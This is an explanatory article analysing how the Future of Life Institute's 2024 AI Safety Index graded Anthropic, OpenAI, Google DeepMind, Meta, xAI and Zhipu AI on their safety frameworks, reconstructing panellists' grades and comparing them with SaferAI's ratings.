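# How the Future of Life Institute's 2024 AI Safety Index graded companies' safety frameworks

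## What the index set out to grade and how it did so

In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, seven outside experts graded six AI companies on their safety practices. Anthropic got the highest grade for its safety framework, a D+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D-. Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI had published no framework, and each got an F.

### Safety frameworks and the promise to write them

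A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company states which dangerous capabilities it will look for in its models, how it will test for them, and what it will do if they appear. The six companies build general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, and nobody can be certain before training what such a model will be able to do. With a framework, the company decides how to respond before it has a finished product waiting for release.

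The frameworks depend mainly on capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), has one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the October 2024 version, which the experts graded, a model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, make or use such a weapon. To judge this, Anthropic compares what attackers could achieve given full access to the model against what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It assumes the attackers have money and up to a year, but start without specialist knowledge.

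If Anthropic cannot make the case that a model falls below the threshold, it has to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called the ASL-3 Standard (for "AI Safety Level 3"). The standard covers persistent attempts to misuse the model and theft of its weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone with enough hardware could use to run a copy. If Anthropic finds that a model has crossed the threshold before the standard is in place, it may use simpler measures that give the same level of protection. If those fall short, it must go further, for instance by temporarily withdrawing the model. It must also hold back the training of more powerful models while the required security is missing. A promise to stop deploying or developing a model if the safeguards are not ready is called a conditional pause.

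All six companies had promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. They made the promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments"), which the British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024 around an AI summit in Seoul. Google signed for Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy in the AGORA policy archive, lists sixteen original signatories. The frameworks were due by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025.

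They also agreed on much of what such a framework should contain. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples. It would describe the safeguards that keep risk below the thresholds and the process it would follow if a model reached one. If no safeguard could bring the risk below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The commitments were voluntary, and they required fairly little outside scrutiny. A company had to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and others take part in assessing its risks and its adherence to its own framework, so it could apparently comply by explaining that they take no part.

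FLI stopped collecting evidence on 27 November 2024 and published the index on 11 December, about two months before the Paris summit deadline. The three companies without a framework had therefore not yet missed the deadline when they were graded.

### The institute and its panel

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and it is an advocate as well as an evaluator. FLI's *Our mission* gives 2014 as the institute's founding year and describes its purpose as steering powerful technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme risks. It also states FLI's belief that companies are developing the most advanced AI in an unsafe and unaccountable way.

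FLI had acted on that belief the year before the index. In March 2023, Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not quickly agree to pause. A few days later, Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) clarified that the letter did not ask for a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market. The letter has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It asked laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent outsiders would audit and oversee. The index also made outside oversight a condition for the better grades.

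Max Tegmark, FLI's president and a professor at MIT, invited the seven panellists, five of whom are professors. Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, founded the Mila AI institute and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. David Krueger, also at the Université de Montréal, does technical research on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. Tegan Maharaj, of HEC Montréal, runs a laboratory on ecological risk and responsible AI. Atoosa Kasirzadeh is a philosopher and AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. The other two are Jessica Newman, who directs the AI Security Initiative at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth campaign group Encode Justice.

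According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), the panellists volunteered, and FLI drew more on academia than on industry to limit conflicts of interest. That does not make the panel a neutral sample of opinion on AI risk. The Decoder lists Bengio and Russell among the signatories of the pause letter, and Encode Justice had joined FLI in an open letter on licensing AI in October 2023. Elon Musk also signed the pause letter, so some panellists shared common ground with the head of xAI, one of the companies being graded.

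In FLI's press release, *AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024), Tegmark said that FLI wanted to give the public a clear picture of where the companies stand on safety. FLI also hoped that public grades would push the companies to do better. It has continued the index since then. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

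### From evidence to grading sheets

For the 2024 edition, FLI chose companies that it expected to be able to build the most powerful models by 2025, and included Zhipu AI so that the index would cover a Chinese developer. The index has six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety Strategy, Governance & Accountability, and Transparency & Communication. These contain 42 indicators, each an item of evidence that could distinguish the companies. FLI left out safety measures for which it could not find conclusive evidence of a difference between companies.

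Safety Frameworks has eight indicators. FLI took the structure from publications by two research groups, the Centre for the Governance of AI and METR.

- Risk domains: the kinds of danger that the framework covers, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.
- Risk thresholds: the levels of capability or risk that call for stronger safeguards.
- Model evaluations: how the company tests its models, how often, and how hard it tries to draw out their full abilities.
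- Decision making: who inside the company weighs the results and decides whether to go ahead.
- Risk mitigations: the safeguards themselves, both against misuse and against theft of the model.
- Conditional pauses: what the company does if the safeguards are not ready in time.
- Adherence: the internal arrangements meant to make sure that staff follow the framework.
- Assurance: any commitment to let people outside the company oversee how it applies the framework.

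FLI gathered evidence from 14 May to 27 November 2024, mostly from public material, including research papers, policy documents, news articles and industry reports. It also sent the companies a survey of 85 numbered questions (seven of them boxes for clarifying other answers) on subjects from cybersecurity to existential safety. Several questions directly concerned safety frameworks. One asked whether the company had publicly set a threshold, based on tests, at which it would withhold a model and pause development until it had adequate safeguards. Another asked for the highest probability of a global catastrophe that the company would accept without pausing. The response was patchy. A company that did not engage with the questions lost one grade step in Transparency & Communication, which did not affect its grade for safety frameworks.

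FLI then condensed the material into grading sheets, which linked to the original sources and marked anything a company had supplied itself. The Safety Frameworks sheet set the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind side by side for each indicator, using a mix of FLI's summaries and long quotations. Panellists could follow the links to the full policies or grade from the sheet alone.

### What the letters meant

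The panel received the sheets after 27 November, which left at most two weeks before publication. FLI asked each panellist to give every company a letter for the domain as a whole, with a short justification and recommendations for improvement. The scale was absolute: panellists were to hold each company against a written description of each letter, and not simply rank the six against one another. For Safety Frameworks the descriptions come to this:

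| Grade | Protection | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| A | The framework rigorously guarantees that risk stays at a level society can accept | Strong enforcement from outside reliably makes the company comply |
| B | The framework protects society from unacceptable risk with high confidence | Strong oversight from outside makes sure that the company complies |
| C | The framework probably protects society from unacceptable risk | Some oversight from outside encourages the company to comply |
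| D | The framework might protect society, or the company is still developing it and has not published it | No requirement |
| F | The framework cannot prevent unacceptable risk, or the company has no plan to write one | No requirement |

Every grade from C upward therefore requires both adequate content and some form of external oversight. Read strictly, the scale limits a company with excellent thresholds and safeguards to the D range if nobody outside can check its compliance. This is a much harder test than the Seoul commitments, under which companies had to explain outside involvement but were not required to have it. A company could therefore fully keep its Seoul promise and still not earn a C.

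The grading scale is more lenient at the bottom than readers might expect. A company qualified for a D if it was still writing its framework or if its published framework might work. It got an F only if it had no plan to write a framework or had one that could not work.

FLI called the descriptions a rough rubric, encouraged panellists to weigh the indicators as they saw fit, and let them draw on knowledge beyond the sheets. Panellists could also skip domains they knew less well. FLI reports that at least four people graded each domain, so between four and seven graded the safety frameworks.

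### From letters to scores and back

FLI converted the panellists' letter grades to numbers on the scale American universities use for grade averages. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. On the usual pattern, a C is worth 2.0, a C- 1.7, a D+ 1.3, a D 1.0 and a D- 0.7. FLI then averaged each company's grades in each domain to get its score for that domain. FLI told the panel in the grading instructions that it planned to add a third of a grade for xAI and Zhipu AI, because they were smaller companies behind the leaders. It later dropped the bonus for simplicity and reports that this did not change the ranking.

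The six domains count equally in the overall grade. Averaging the domain scores gives the published overall score exactly for four companies and to within 0.02 for Zhipu AI and Meta. Safety Frameworks, which has eight indicators, therefore makes up a sixth of a company's overall score, as does Existential Safety Strategy, which has four.

Last, FLI converted the scores back into letters. It appears to have rounded down any average that fell between two letters. This rule is inferred from the published figures, but every letter on the scorecard fits it. Anthropic scored 2.67 in Risk Assessment, just below the 2.7 needed for a B-, and received a C+. Meta's overall score of 0.65 was much closer to a D- (0.7) than to zero, but Meta received an F. Rounding down lowers a grade by at most a third of a letter over most of the scale, but by more at the bottom, where there is no grade between D- and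 F. Any average below 0.7 becomes an F, even if some panellists gave a passing grade.

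## The grade each company received and the panel's reasons

The table shows the averages that the Future of Life Institute published for the Safety Frameworks domain, next to each company's overall result.

| Company | Framework grade | Framework score | Overall grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | 1.67 | C | 2.13 |
| OpenAI | D- | 0.90 | D+ | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | D- | 0.80 | D+ | 1.55 |
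| Meta | F | 0.35 | F | 0.65 |
| xAI | F | 0.35 | D- | 0.75 |
| Zhipu AI | F | 0.35 | D | 1.11 |

Anthropic missed a C- by 0.03 points. It scored well above OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI finished a tenth of a point ahead of Google DeepMind, but that gap means little with at most seven people grading. Google DeepMind came second overall but third in safety frameworks, its weakest of the six domains. Safety frameworks and Existential Safety Strategy were the only domains in which no company reached the C range.

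### The three published frameworks

The three documents were at different stages when the panel compared them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) revised a policy from September 2023, and the new version had been in force for six weeks when FLI stopped collecting evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was almost a year old but still a beta, and FLI told the panel it was unclear whether OpenAI had put all of it into practice. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was still largely a plan, which the company aimed to have in force by early 2025, well before it expected the risks to become real.

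All three companies set thresholds for biological weapons and for models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for cyberattacks and for models that act on their own, for instance by acquiring resources and running copies of themselves. OpenAI also set one for persuasion, and assigned staff to look for dangers not yet on its list. Anthropic promised to investigate cyberattacks but did not specify any safeguards in advance. It left persuasion out of its commitments because it thought the subject was too poorly understood.

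The companies also divided each danger into levels differently. Anthropic had one threshold per danger and one stricter set of safeguards, the ASL-3 Standard. It was still working on the thresholds for the next level. Google DeepMind had seven "Critical Capability Levels", one or two for each danger. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical for each danger, once without its safeguards and once with them. The rating without safeguards determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model from theft, and the rating with them determined whether it could release the model or develop it further. OpenAI called its estimates of these levels speculative.

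### One threshold in all three: biological weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI grouped biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, while Google DeepMind's levels covered only biological threats. The table shows how each framework would classify a model, depending on whom it could help and with what.

| What the model can do | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
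| Help an expert make a known weapon | No threshold | Medium | No threshold |
| Help someone with basic training make a weapon | ASL-3 threshold | High | Amateur level |
| Help an expert develop a new weapon | No threshold | High, or critical if the weapon is highly dangerous | Expert level |
| Help anyone at all make a known weapon | Same ASL-3 threshold | Critical | Same amateur level |

Suppose a model could help someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology make a known pathogen. Anthropic would have to meet the full ASL-3 Standard. OpenAI would have to harden its security and delay the release until its safeguards lowered the model's risk rating to medium. Google DeepMind would have to draw up a response plan.

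A model that could help a virologist with a doctorate design a new pathogen would cross a threshold at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not at Anthropic, whose threshold is about people with basic technical training. The difference may matter less than it seems, since such a model would probably help beginners too. OpenAI's framework makes the finest distinctions of the three at the highest risk levels. It also rates a model as critical if the model could run the whole process through laboratory equipment without human help, and OpenAI would then have to stop developing it until safeguards lowered the rating to high.

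The baselines also differ. Only Anthropic's has a date, 2023. OpenAI compares a model's help with existing resources such as textbooks and search engines, and Google DeepMind compares it with "other means". A baseline without a date can change over time. Once older chatbots offer the same help as a new model, the new model adds little beyond the baseline, even if that help is dangerous.

### Testing and decisions

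Each company linked new rounds of testing to "effective compute", which counts both the computing power used in training and improvements in algorithms. A fourfold rise means that a model performs as well as its predecessor would have if trained with four times the computing power. OpenAI promised new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic's policy called for them after a fourfold rise, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

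Anthropic roughly estimated that the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. At that pace, the compute triggers alone would require OpenAI to test about every ten weeks, Anthropic about every five months and Google DeepMind about every six months.

Frequent tests are of little use if they miss what a model can do, so OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that had no safeguards and were fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. Anthropic said it would assume that attackers might steal the model or bypass its safety training, and would give its testers the resources a realistic attacker would have. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "working to equip" its testers with the best available techniques.

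Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a model is safely below a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Before releasing a model, they must share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is an independent body that appoints some of the directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company.

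OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, also makes the final management decision. A Preparedness team runs the tests and reports monthly to a Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do, but the chief executive can decide without the group. OpenAI explicitly lets its board reverse the decision, whereas Anthropic promised only to share the decision with its board first. The grading sheet quotes Google DeepMind's promise of a response plan but doesn't name anyone who would approve it.

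### Safeguards and pauses

Anthropic gave the most detail on safeguards. Its ASL-3 Standard has seven criteria for deployment and four for security. Under one of them, Anthropic must show through testing that people with realistic resources are highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from the model. It must also show that it can find and fix breaches quickly. The security criteria are meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and most disloyal employees, but not state hackers who target Anthropic in particular. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its staff for security and related work.

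OpenAI promised to harden its security once a model reached a high risk rating before safeguards were applied. It listed steps that this "might require", such as restricting access to a few named people. Google DeepMind described five levels of security, from ordinary industry practice to specialised hardware, but presented them as measures that "may be applied". The quoted text did not specify which level a given capability would require.

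The three pause promises also differ in how much leeway they give the companies. Anthropic said it would withdraw a model as a last resort, or delete its weights if the problem was security, but added that this "should rarely be necessary". It would pause training only over security, so training could continue while safeguards against misuse were still missing.

OpenAI's rule was not to release a model rated above medium after safeguards, or develop one rated above high except to make it safer. But it could lower a rating by limiting the model to trusted users. Google DeepMind wrote that it would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. Read literally, this lets it run more tests instead of pausing, as long as it doesn't release a model with a critical capability without suitable safeguards. By July 2026, reviewers for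 a later edition of the index had found that all three companies had weakened or dropped their pause commitments, Axios reported.

### Internal compliance and outside checks

Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promised to protect them from retaliation and to give them a way to reach the board if the complaint was about that officer. It also promised to hold emergency exercises and not to use contracts to discourage employees from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI would let its staff see reports and decisions, with sensitive parts removed, and hold a safety drill at least once a year. The sheet has only "No relevant information" for Google DeepMind under internal compliance.

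Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to bring in outsiders, but for different tasks. Anthropic would commission a review about once a year to check whether it had followed its main procedures, not whether the outcome was safe. Anthropic also promised to publish summaries of its assessments and to notify the US government if a model needed the ASL-3 Standard.

OpenAI's auditors would examine the tests more closely, by reproducing the results or checking the methods behind them. But OpenAI's own advisory group, management or board would decide how often audits took place, and two worked examples in the framework rely on an audit only if OpenAI can find qualified auditors. Google DeepMind was "exploring" when to alert outside bodies and how to involve independent experts. None of the three companies gave an outsider the power to stop a release.

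### The panel's reasons

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a summary of the panel's comments on the frameworks, without the individual grades. According to FLI, the panellists judged all three frameworks insufficient to protect the public from unacceptable risk, but still somewhat effective. This is close to the grading scale's description of a D.

Panellists considered Anthropic's framework the most comprehensive because it included more guidance on implementation. They found the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks too thin for an outsider to judge whether they would be effective. This criticism clearly fits Google DeepMind's framework, which mostly described what the company aimed to do or might do. It applies less clearly to OpenAI's, which defined four levels for each of four dangers and explained the reasoning behind each level. To save space, the sheet quoted only the cybersecurity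 levels, so a panellist who did not open the full document saw a quarter of them. However, OpenAI's safeguards were much less specific than Anthropic's.

The panel also found that no company had defined its conditional pauses well enough. One reviewer suggested that the conditions for a pause should account for outside events and expert opinion. The pauses depended mainly on a company's tests of its own models, so an accident at a competitor, for example, would not have triggered one by itself.

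One expert asked for clearer thresholds and a more precise definition of catastrophe. OpenAI defined it as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or severe harm to "many individuals", without saying how many.

Several panellists objected that companies cannot be trusted to report risk levels accurately without strong external review. They thought Anthropic had done the most on this point, though not enough. In the index's main findings, FLI also reports the panel's view that companies without independent oversight had been unable to resist commercial pressure to cut corners on safety. The panel called for third parties to check whether every company complies with its framework.

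The objection about external review is harder to meet than the others. OpenAI could have answered the complaint about detail by writing a longer document, but external review requires an outside body with access to the company's evidence. For the highest grades, that body would also need some means of enforcement.

In a comment on the whole index, published on its Future of Life Institute page, Stuart Russell said that nothing the companies were doing provided a quantitative guarantee of safety, and that such guarantees might be impossible with the current approach to AI. An A for a safety framework requires a rigorous guarantee that risk stays acceptable, so if Russell is right, no company could have earned an A just by writing a better framework.

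Under Governance & Accountability, reviewers also praised Anthropic's policy and Google DeepMind's commitment to safety frameworks, so the frameworks probably helped the overall grades more than the framework scores suggest.

### What the panel had on xAI, Zhipu AI and Meta

FLI reports that the reviewers could assess only the three published frameworks. The side-by-side comparison had no columns for the other three companies, which the sheet described as still developing theirs. Those three all received an F, though the panel had quite different information about each of them.

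xAI had told FLI the most about its plans. In its survey answers, it said that its risk tolerance would appear in its upcoming "RSP". It also named two capabilities that would lead it to restrict a model: the knowledge of an expert virologist, and the ability to attack critical infrastructure through computer networks. A model at either level would be too dangerous for xAI to release its weights freely or leave access to fine-tuning unrestricted, and xAI would check the identity of its users. FLI mentioned the plan and the two thresholds in a footnote to the grading sheet.

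These answers covered only a small part of what a framework contains. xAI did not explain how it would test for the two capabilities. It said that testing during training did not apply to it yet because its models were not at the frontier. It had no safety team, although it was starting interviews. When asked about internal audits, its safety adviser Dan Hendrycks wrote that he went to "various random meetings to see what's happening".

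Zhipu AI also completed the survey, but it answered "Not convenient to disclose" when FLI asked about limits on releasing weights, on fine-tuning and on access for unidentified users, and about tests during training. It said it had not publicly set a threshold at which it would withhold a model and pause development.

Zhipu AI gave one figure for its risk tolerance, a "leakage rate" of 0.02% for content security, with no leakage in the most serious category. This seems to refer to forbidden material getting past its filters rather than to what its models can do. Its staffing also suggests a focus on content, which occupies 48 of the 50 people in its Information Security Center. The company also reported that it assessed risks before training and shared the results of its pre-release assessments with the government. Neither Zhipu AI nor xAI answered the question of what probability of global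 catastrophe it would accept without pausing.

Meta did not answer the survey questions. It instead sent FLI links to five public documents, none of which was a safety framework: two blog posts on responsible development, the research paper on its Llama 3 models, a paper on cybersecurity tests, and an essay by Mark Zuckerberg in favour of open-source AI.

The panel did have evidence elsewhere in the grading sheets that Meta tested for some of the dangers frameworks cover. In one trial, 62 employees attempted hacking challenges, first with only the internet and then with the model as well. In another, pairs of people spent six hours planning a chemical or biological attack, some with the model and some without, and experts compared the plans. FLI noted that Meta's descriptions did not mention removing the model's safeguards for these trials.

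That omission matters more for Meta than for its competitors, because Meta publishes its models' weights and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards with further training. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that it might be difficult or impossible for a model with public weights to pass the ASL-3 misuse tests. Meta had not published a threshold, and it would have to set and apply one before release because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

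## Whether the grades hold up when checked

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) contains average scores but not the individual panellists' grades. The averages still narrow those grades down a good deal, because each panellist had only thirteen possible grades to choose from.

### A reconstruction of the individual grades

The reconstruction assumes that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) used the usual number for each letter grade, counted all graders equally and rounded each average to two decimals. There could have been four to seven graders, but only six fits the framework scores. With five or seven graders, an average could be 0.34 or 0.36 but not 0.35. With four, Google DeepMind's 0.80 would require a total of 3.2, which no combination of four grades produces.

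| Company | Average | Total from six graders | Grades that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.67 | 10.0 | Several sets, such as four C and two D |
| OpenAI | 0.90 | 5.4 | Several sets, such as four D- and two D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 0.80 | 4.8 | Several sets, such as five D- and one D+ |
| Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI (each) | 0.35 | 2.1 | Only three D- and three F |

Anthropic's six grades added up to 10.0, and it needed 10.2 for a C-. If one grader had given a grade one step higher, for example a D+ instead of a D, the total would have been 10.3, enough for a C-. At least one grader must have given Anthropic a C or better, because six grades of C- or lower cannot add up to exactly 10.0. Any grader who did so probably thought that the framework would protect society, but the published letter is in the range for frameworks that only might.

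Google DeepMind was just as close to a different letter. Every set of grades that fits its total includes at least two D- grades. If one of those graders had given an F, the average would have dropped to 0.68 and the company would have received an F. OpenAI had a slightly larger margin and would have kept its D- after the same change. With so few graders, the letters for Anthropic and Google DeepMind are much less reliable than they look on a scorecard.

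### The F for frameworks still in development

The F grades for Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI are the hardest to reconcile with FLI's own rules. The scale allowed a D for a framework still in development, and the grading sheet described their missing frameworks as in development. On a literal reading, each company should have received a D.

For each of the three companies, the graders seem to have split evenly, with three giving a D- and three an F. The average of 0.35 is exactly halfway between the two grades, and FLI published it as an F because it rounds down.

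There is a reasonable case for the F. A promise to write a framework protects nobody in the meantime, and the three companies were already releasing models. FLI also meant its scale only as a rough guide. The panel had little evidence that the companies had a plan. xAI had at least told FLI about its upcoming policy and named two thresholds, but for Meta and Zhipu AI the panel had little more than their signatures on the Seoul commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists Zhipu AI among six signatories that had still not published a framework.

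A plain D is worth 1.0, which is more than OpenAI's 0.90 or Google DeepMind's 0.80. Giving a D to the three companies with no published framework would also have ranked them above two that had published theirs. Some graders may have chosen lower marks to avoid this, although FLI had asked them not to grade the companies merely against one another.

One argument against the F is that the companies had until February 2025 to publish their frameworks, and FLI had told the panel so. The companies had not refused to write frameworks or written useless ones, but a reader who sees an F is likely to conclude that they had done one or the other. xAI also got the same grade as Meta, although xAI had described some of its plans and Meta had not.

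An earlier review ran into the same difficulty. Before the first AI safety summit in 2023, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge compared companies' safety policies with British government guidance. It took marks off Google DeepMind because the company was still preparing its policy on scaling up its models' capabilities. The deduction affected only one part of the assessment, and the company still scored 75% overall, against 82% for Anthropic. FLI, by contrast, asked for a single letter grade on a domain that consisted almost entirely of the missing document.

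The F is a fair judgement of how well the three companies' frameworks protected the public in December 2024, but it is hard to defend under the published scale, especially for xAI. FLI could have avoided the problem by marking the companies "not yet published". The ambiguity remained in December 2025, when Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) gave Zhipu AI a D- for its safety framework even though the company had not published one.

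The choice between D and F made little difference to the overall results, because safety frameworks count for a sixth of the total. With a D in this domain, xAI's overall score would have risen from 0.75 to 0.86 and Zhipu AI's from 1.11 to 1.22, but xAI would have kept its D- and Zhipu AI its D. Meta's score would have risen from 0.65 to about 0.76, lifting its overall grade from F to D-, and even a D- in this domain would have been just enough to do that. The six companies would have stayed in the same order. But Meta was the only company with an F overall, and at least one headline about the index led with it.

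### Doubts about the method

Published criticism of the 2024 index seems scarce. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists coverage in TIME, IEEE Spectrum and Tom's Guide, but judging by their headlines, these articles reported the grades without testing them. Even so, the method has several weaknesses, and FLI or other graders have tried to address some of them.

The letter definitions are broad. A C means that a framework "will probably" protect society and a D that it "might", and panellists had to decide for themselves where the boundary lay. The definitions also combine the quality of the framework with the strength of outside checks, so a single letter cannot show which was lacking.

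Three months before the index, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a more detailed rubric, which grades frameworks from A to F on each of seven criteria. These are credibility (how likely the framework is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it), robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment of the responsible staff, transparency and external scrutiny. The rubric includes 21 indicators to guide the graders. The three researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, thought a single overall score would lose important nuances. They preferred a survey of more than 20 experts, though they doubted that so many would often be available, and suggested that graders also report how far the experts disagreed. If FLI had done that, readers would have seen the even split over the F grades.

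More detailed criteria would still have required judgement. Alaga and colleagues acknowledged that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders may struggle to tell the six quality levels apart. FLI moved towards finer criteria the following year. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) shows that the evidence for the July 2025 edition included weighted scores on points such as whether a company justifies leaving out a type of risk.

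The scale is also strict, because it grades companies against a fixed standard that none of them had promised to meet, not against one another. That makes sense for a technology whose failures could be catastrophic, but it means that a D+ is little indication of how much effort a company has made.

Another reason to doubt the grades is that the panel mostly graded documents. A company can write a good policy and ignore it, or take careful precautions that it never describes. Stelling and colleagues give an example of a company not following its policy: xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. The index does cover some conduct in other domains, such as the tests that companies ran before release. And a framework is meant to let outsiders know in advance what a company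 will do, so it is fair to mark a company down for a commitment it has not published. But a good framework grade is not evidence that a company follows its framework, and neither FLI nor its panel audited the companies from the inside.

FLI also told panellists that xAI and Zhipu AI would get a bonus, then dropped it. A panellist who expected the bonus might have graded the two companies as strictly as the leaders, leaving FLI to adjust for their size. There is no sign that this affected scores in this domain, since both companies got the same score as Meta, which was never due a bonus.

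FLI's claim that the decision did not affect the overall ranking is less certain. The bonus was a third of a "grade step" in the instructions but "1/3 extra point" in the description of the method. A third of a point would have taken Zhipu AI from 1.11 to 1.44, past OpenAI's 1.32. FLI's claim is correct only if it meant the smaller bonus, about a tenth of a point. The size of the bonus makes no difference to the framework grades, because even a third of a point would have left xAI and Zhipu AI at 0.68, just short of a D-.

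Finally, the president of a campaigning organisation chose the panel. FLI defends the choice by citing its preference for academics and, in Max Tegmark's words, the reviewers' "decades of combined experience in AI and risk assessment". The panel could still have been more worried about AI than experts in general. Such a panel might grade every company harshly, but it is less clear why it would favour one over another. xAI failed in this domain even though its head, Elon Musk, had signed FLI's pause letter. A better test is whether other graders put the companies in a similar order.

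### How other graders ranked the frameworks

SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, published its first ratings in October 2024, two months before the index. It scored companies from 0 to 5 on how they identify risks, how they define and analyse acceptable risk, and how they reduce it. TIME reported that Anthropic came first with 2.2, or "moderate", and xAI last with 0. In 2025 SaferAI published a much more detailed assessment, in which Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 0% for a practice the framework does not mention to 100% for an exemplary one. By then Meta and xAI had published frameworks too.

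| Company | FLI panel, 2024 (out of 4.3) | SaferAI, 2024 (out of 5) | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.67 | 2.2 ("moderate") | 34% |
| OpenAI | 0.90 | "Weak" | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.80 | "Weak" | 20% |
| Meta | 0.35 | "Very weak" | 21% |
| xAI | 0.35 | 0 | 16% |
| Zhipu AI | 0.35 | Not rated | No framework |

SaferAI's 2024 ratings almost fully support the panel's order, with Anthropic first, OpenAI and Google DeepMind next, and Meta and xAI last. But the two assessments covered somewhat different material. SaferAI looked at all public documents, including research papers, and left out internal governance. Its ratings had not yet taken Anthropic's October 2024 policy into account, according to its methodology paper, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. The panel graded after that policy appeared and gave heavy weight to outside checks. The assessments are also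 not entirely independent, since FLI named SaferAI's ratings as one of the projects that inspired the index.

In SaferAI's 2025 ratings, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI had shrunk to one percentage point. Both companies had revised their frameworks since the index, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the panel was wrong about the earlier versions. The order can also depend heavily on what graders value. SaferAI gave equal weight to four areas, including risk governance, which covers decision-making, oversight and audits. Anthropic scored 49% in governance and OpenAI 35%. Without that area, OpenAI comes first, averaging about 33% to Anthropic's 29%.

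The largest disagreement between graders concerns Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind in 2025, whereas AI Lab Watch, a project that rates companies on how well they guard against extreme risks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to scope, because they assessed only the frameworks, while AI Lab Watch and FLI's index as a whole also count things like safety research. Meta's framework described more explicitly how a model could lead to a catastrophe and how the company would monitor it after release. Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases that left the decision to the company, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". FLI's panel had also criticised Google DeepMind's earlier framework as too thin, so it largely agrees with Stelling and colleagues on this point.

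SaferAI and FLI also found many of the same faults. SaferAI scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. FLI's panellists had asked for clearer thresholds and firmer conditions for a pause. SaferAI's checklist is limited because it mostly records whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment would work. FLI's broad question about whether a framework would protect society addresses that directly, but the answer depends more on the panellists' opinions.

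SaferAI's percentages look even harsher than FLI's letter grades, and they depend just as much on the standard used. Stelling and colleagues took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their risk management, and called it aspirational. They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks. A company could therefore have scored well above Anthropic's 34% by copying what its competitors had already promised.

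## How the companies responded and what became of their frameworks

Before the panel graded the companies, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave them a chance to add to the evidence through a survey. According to FLI, xAI and Zhipu AI answered the questions, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed to material they had already published. OpenAI decided not to support the project.

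Companies that did not engage lost one step from their transparency grade. FLI had told the panellists about this penalty so that they would not also deduct marks for not engaging. xAI and Zhipu AI came first and second in that domain and would have led even without the penalty. A step is worth about 0.3 points, and adding that to Anthropic's 1.63 would still have left it behind Zhipu AI's 2.17.

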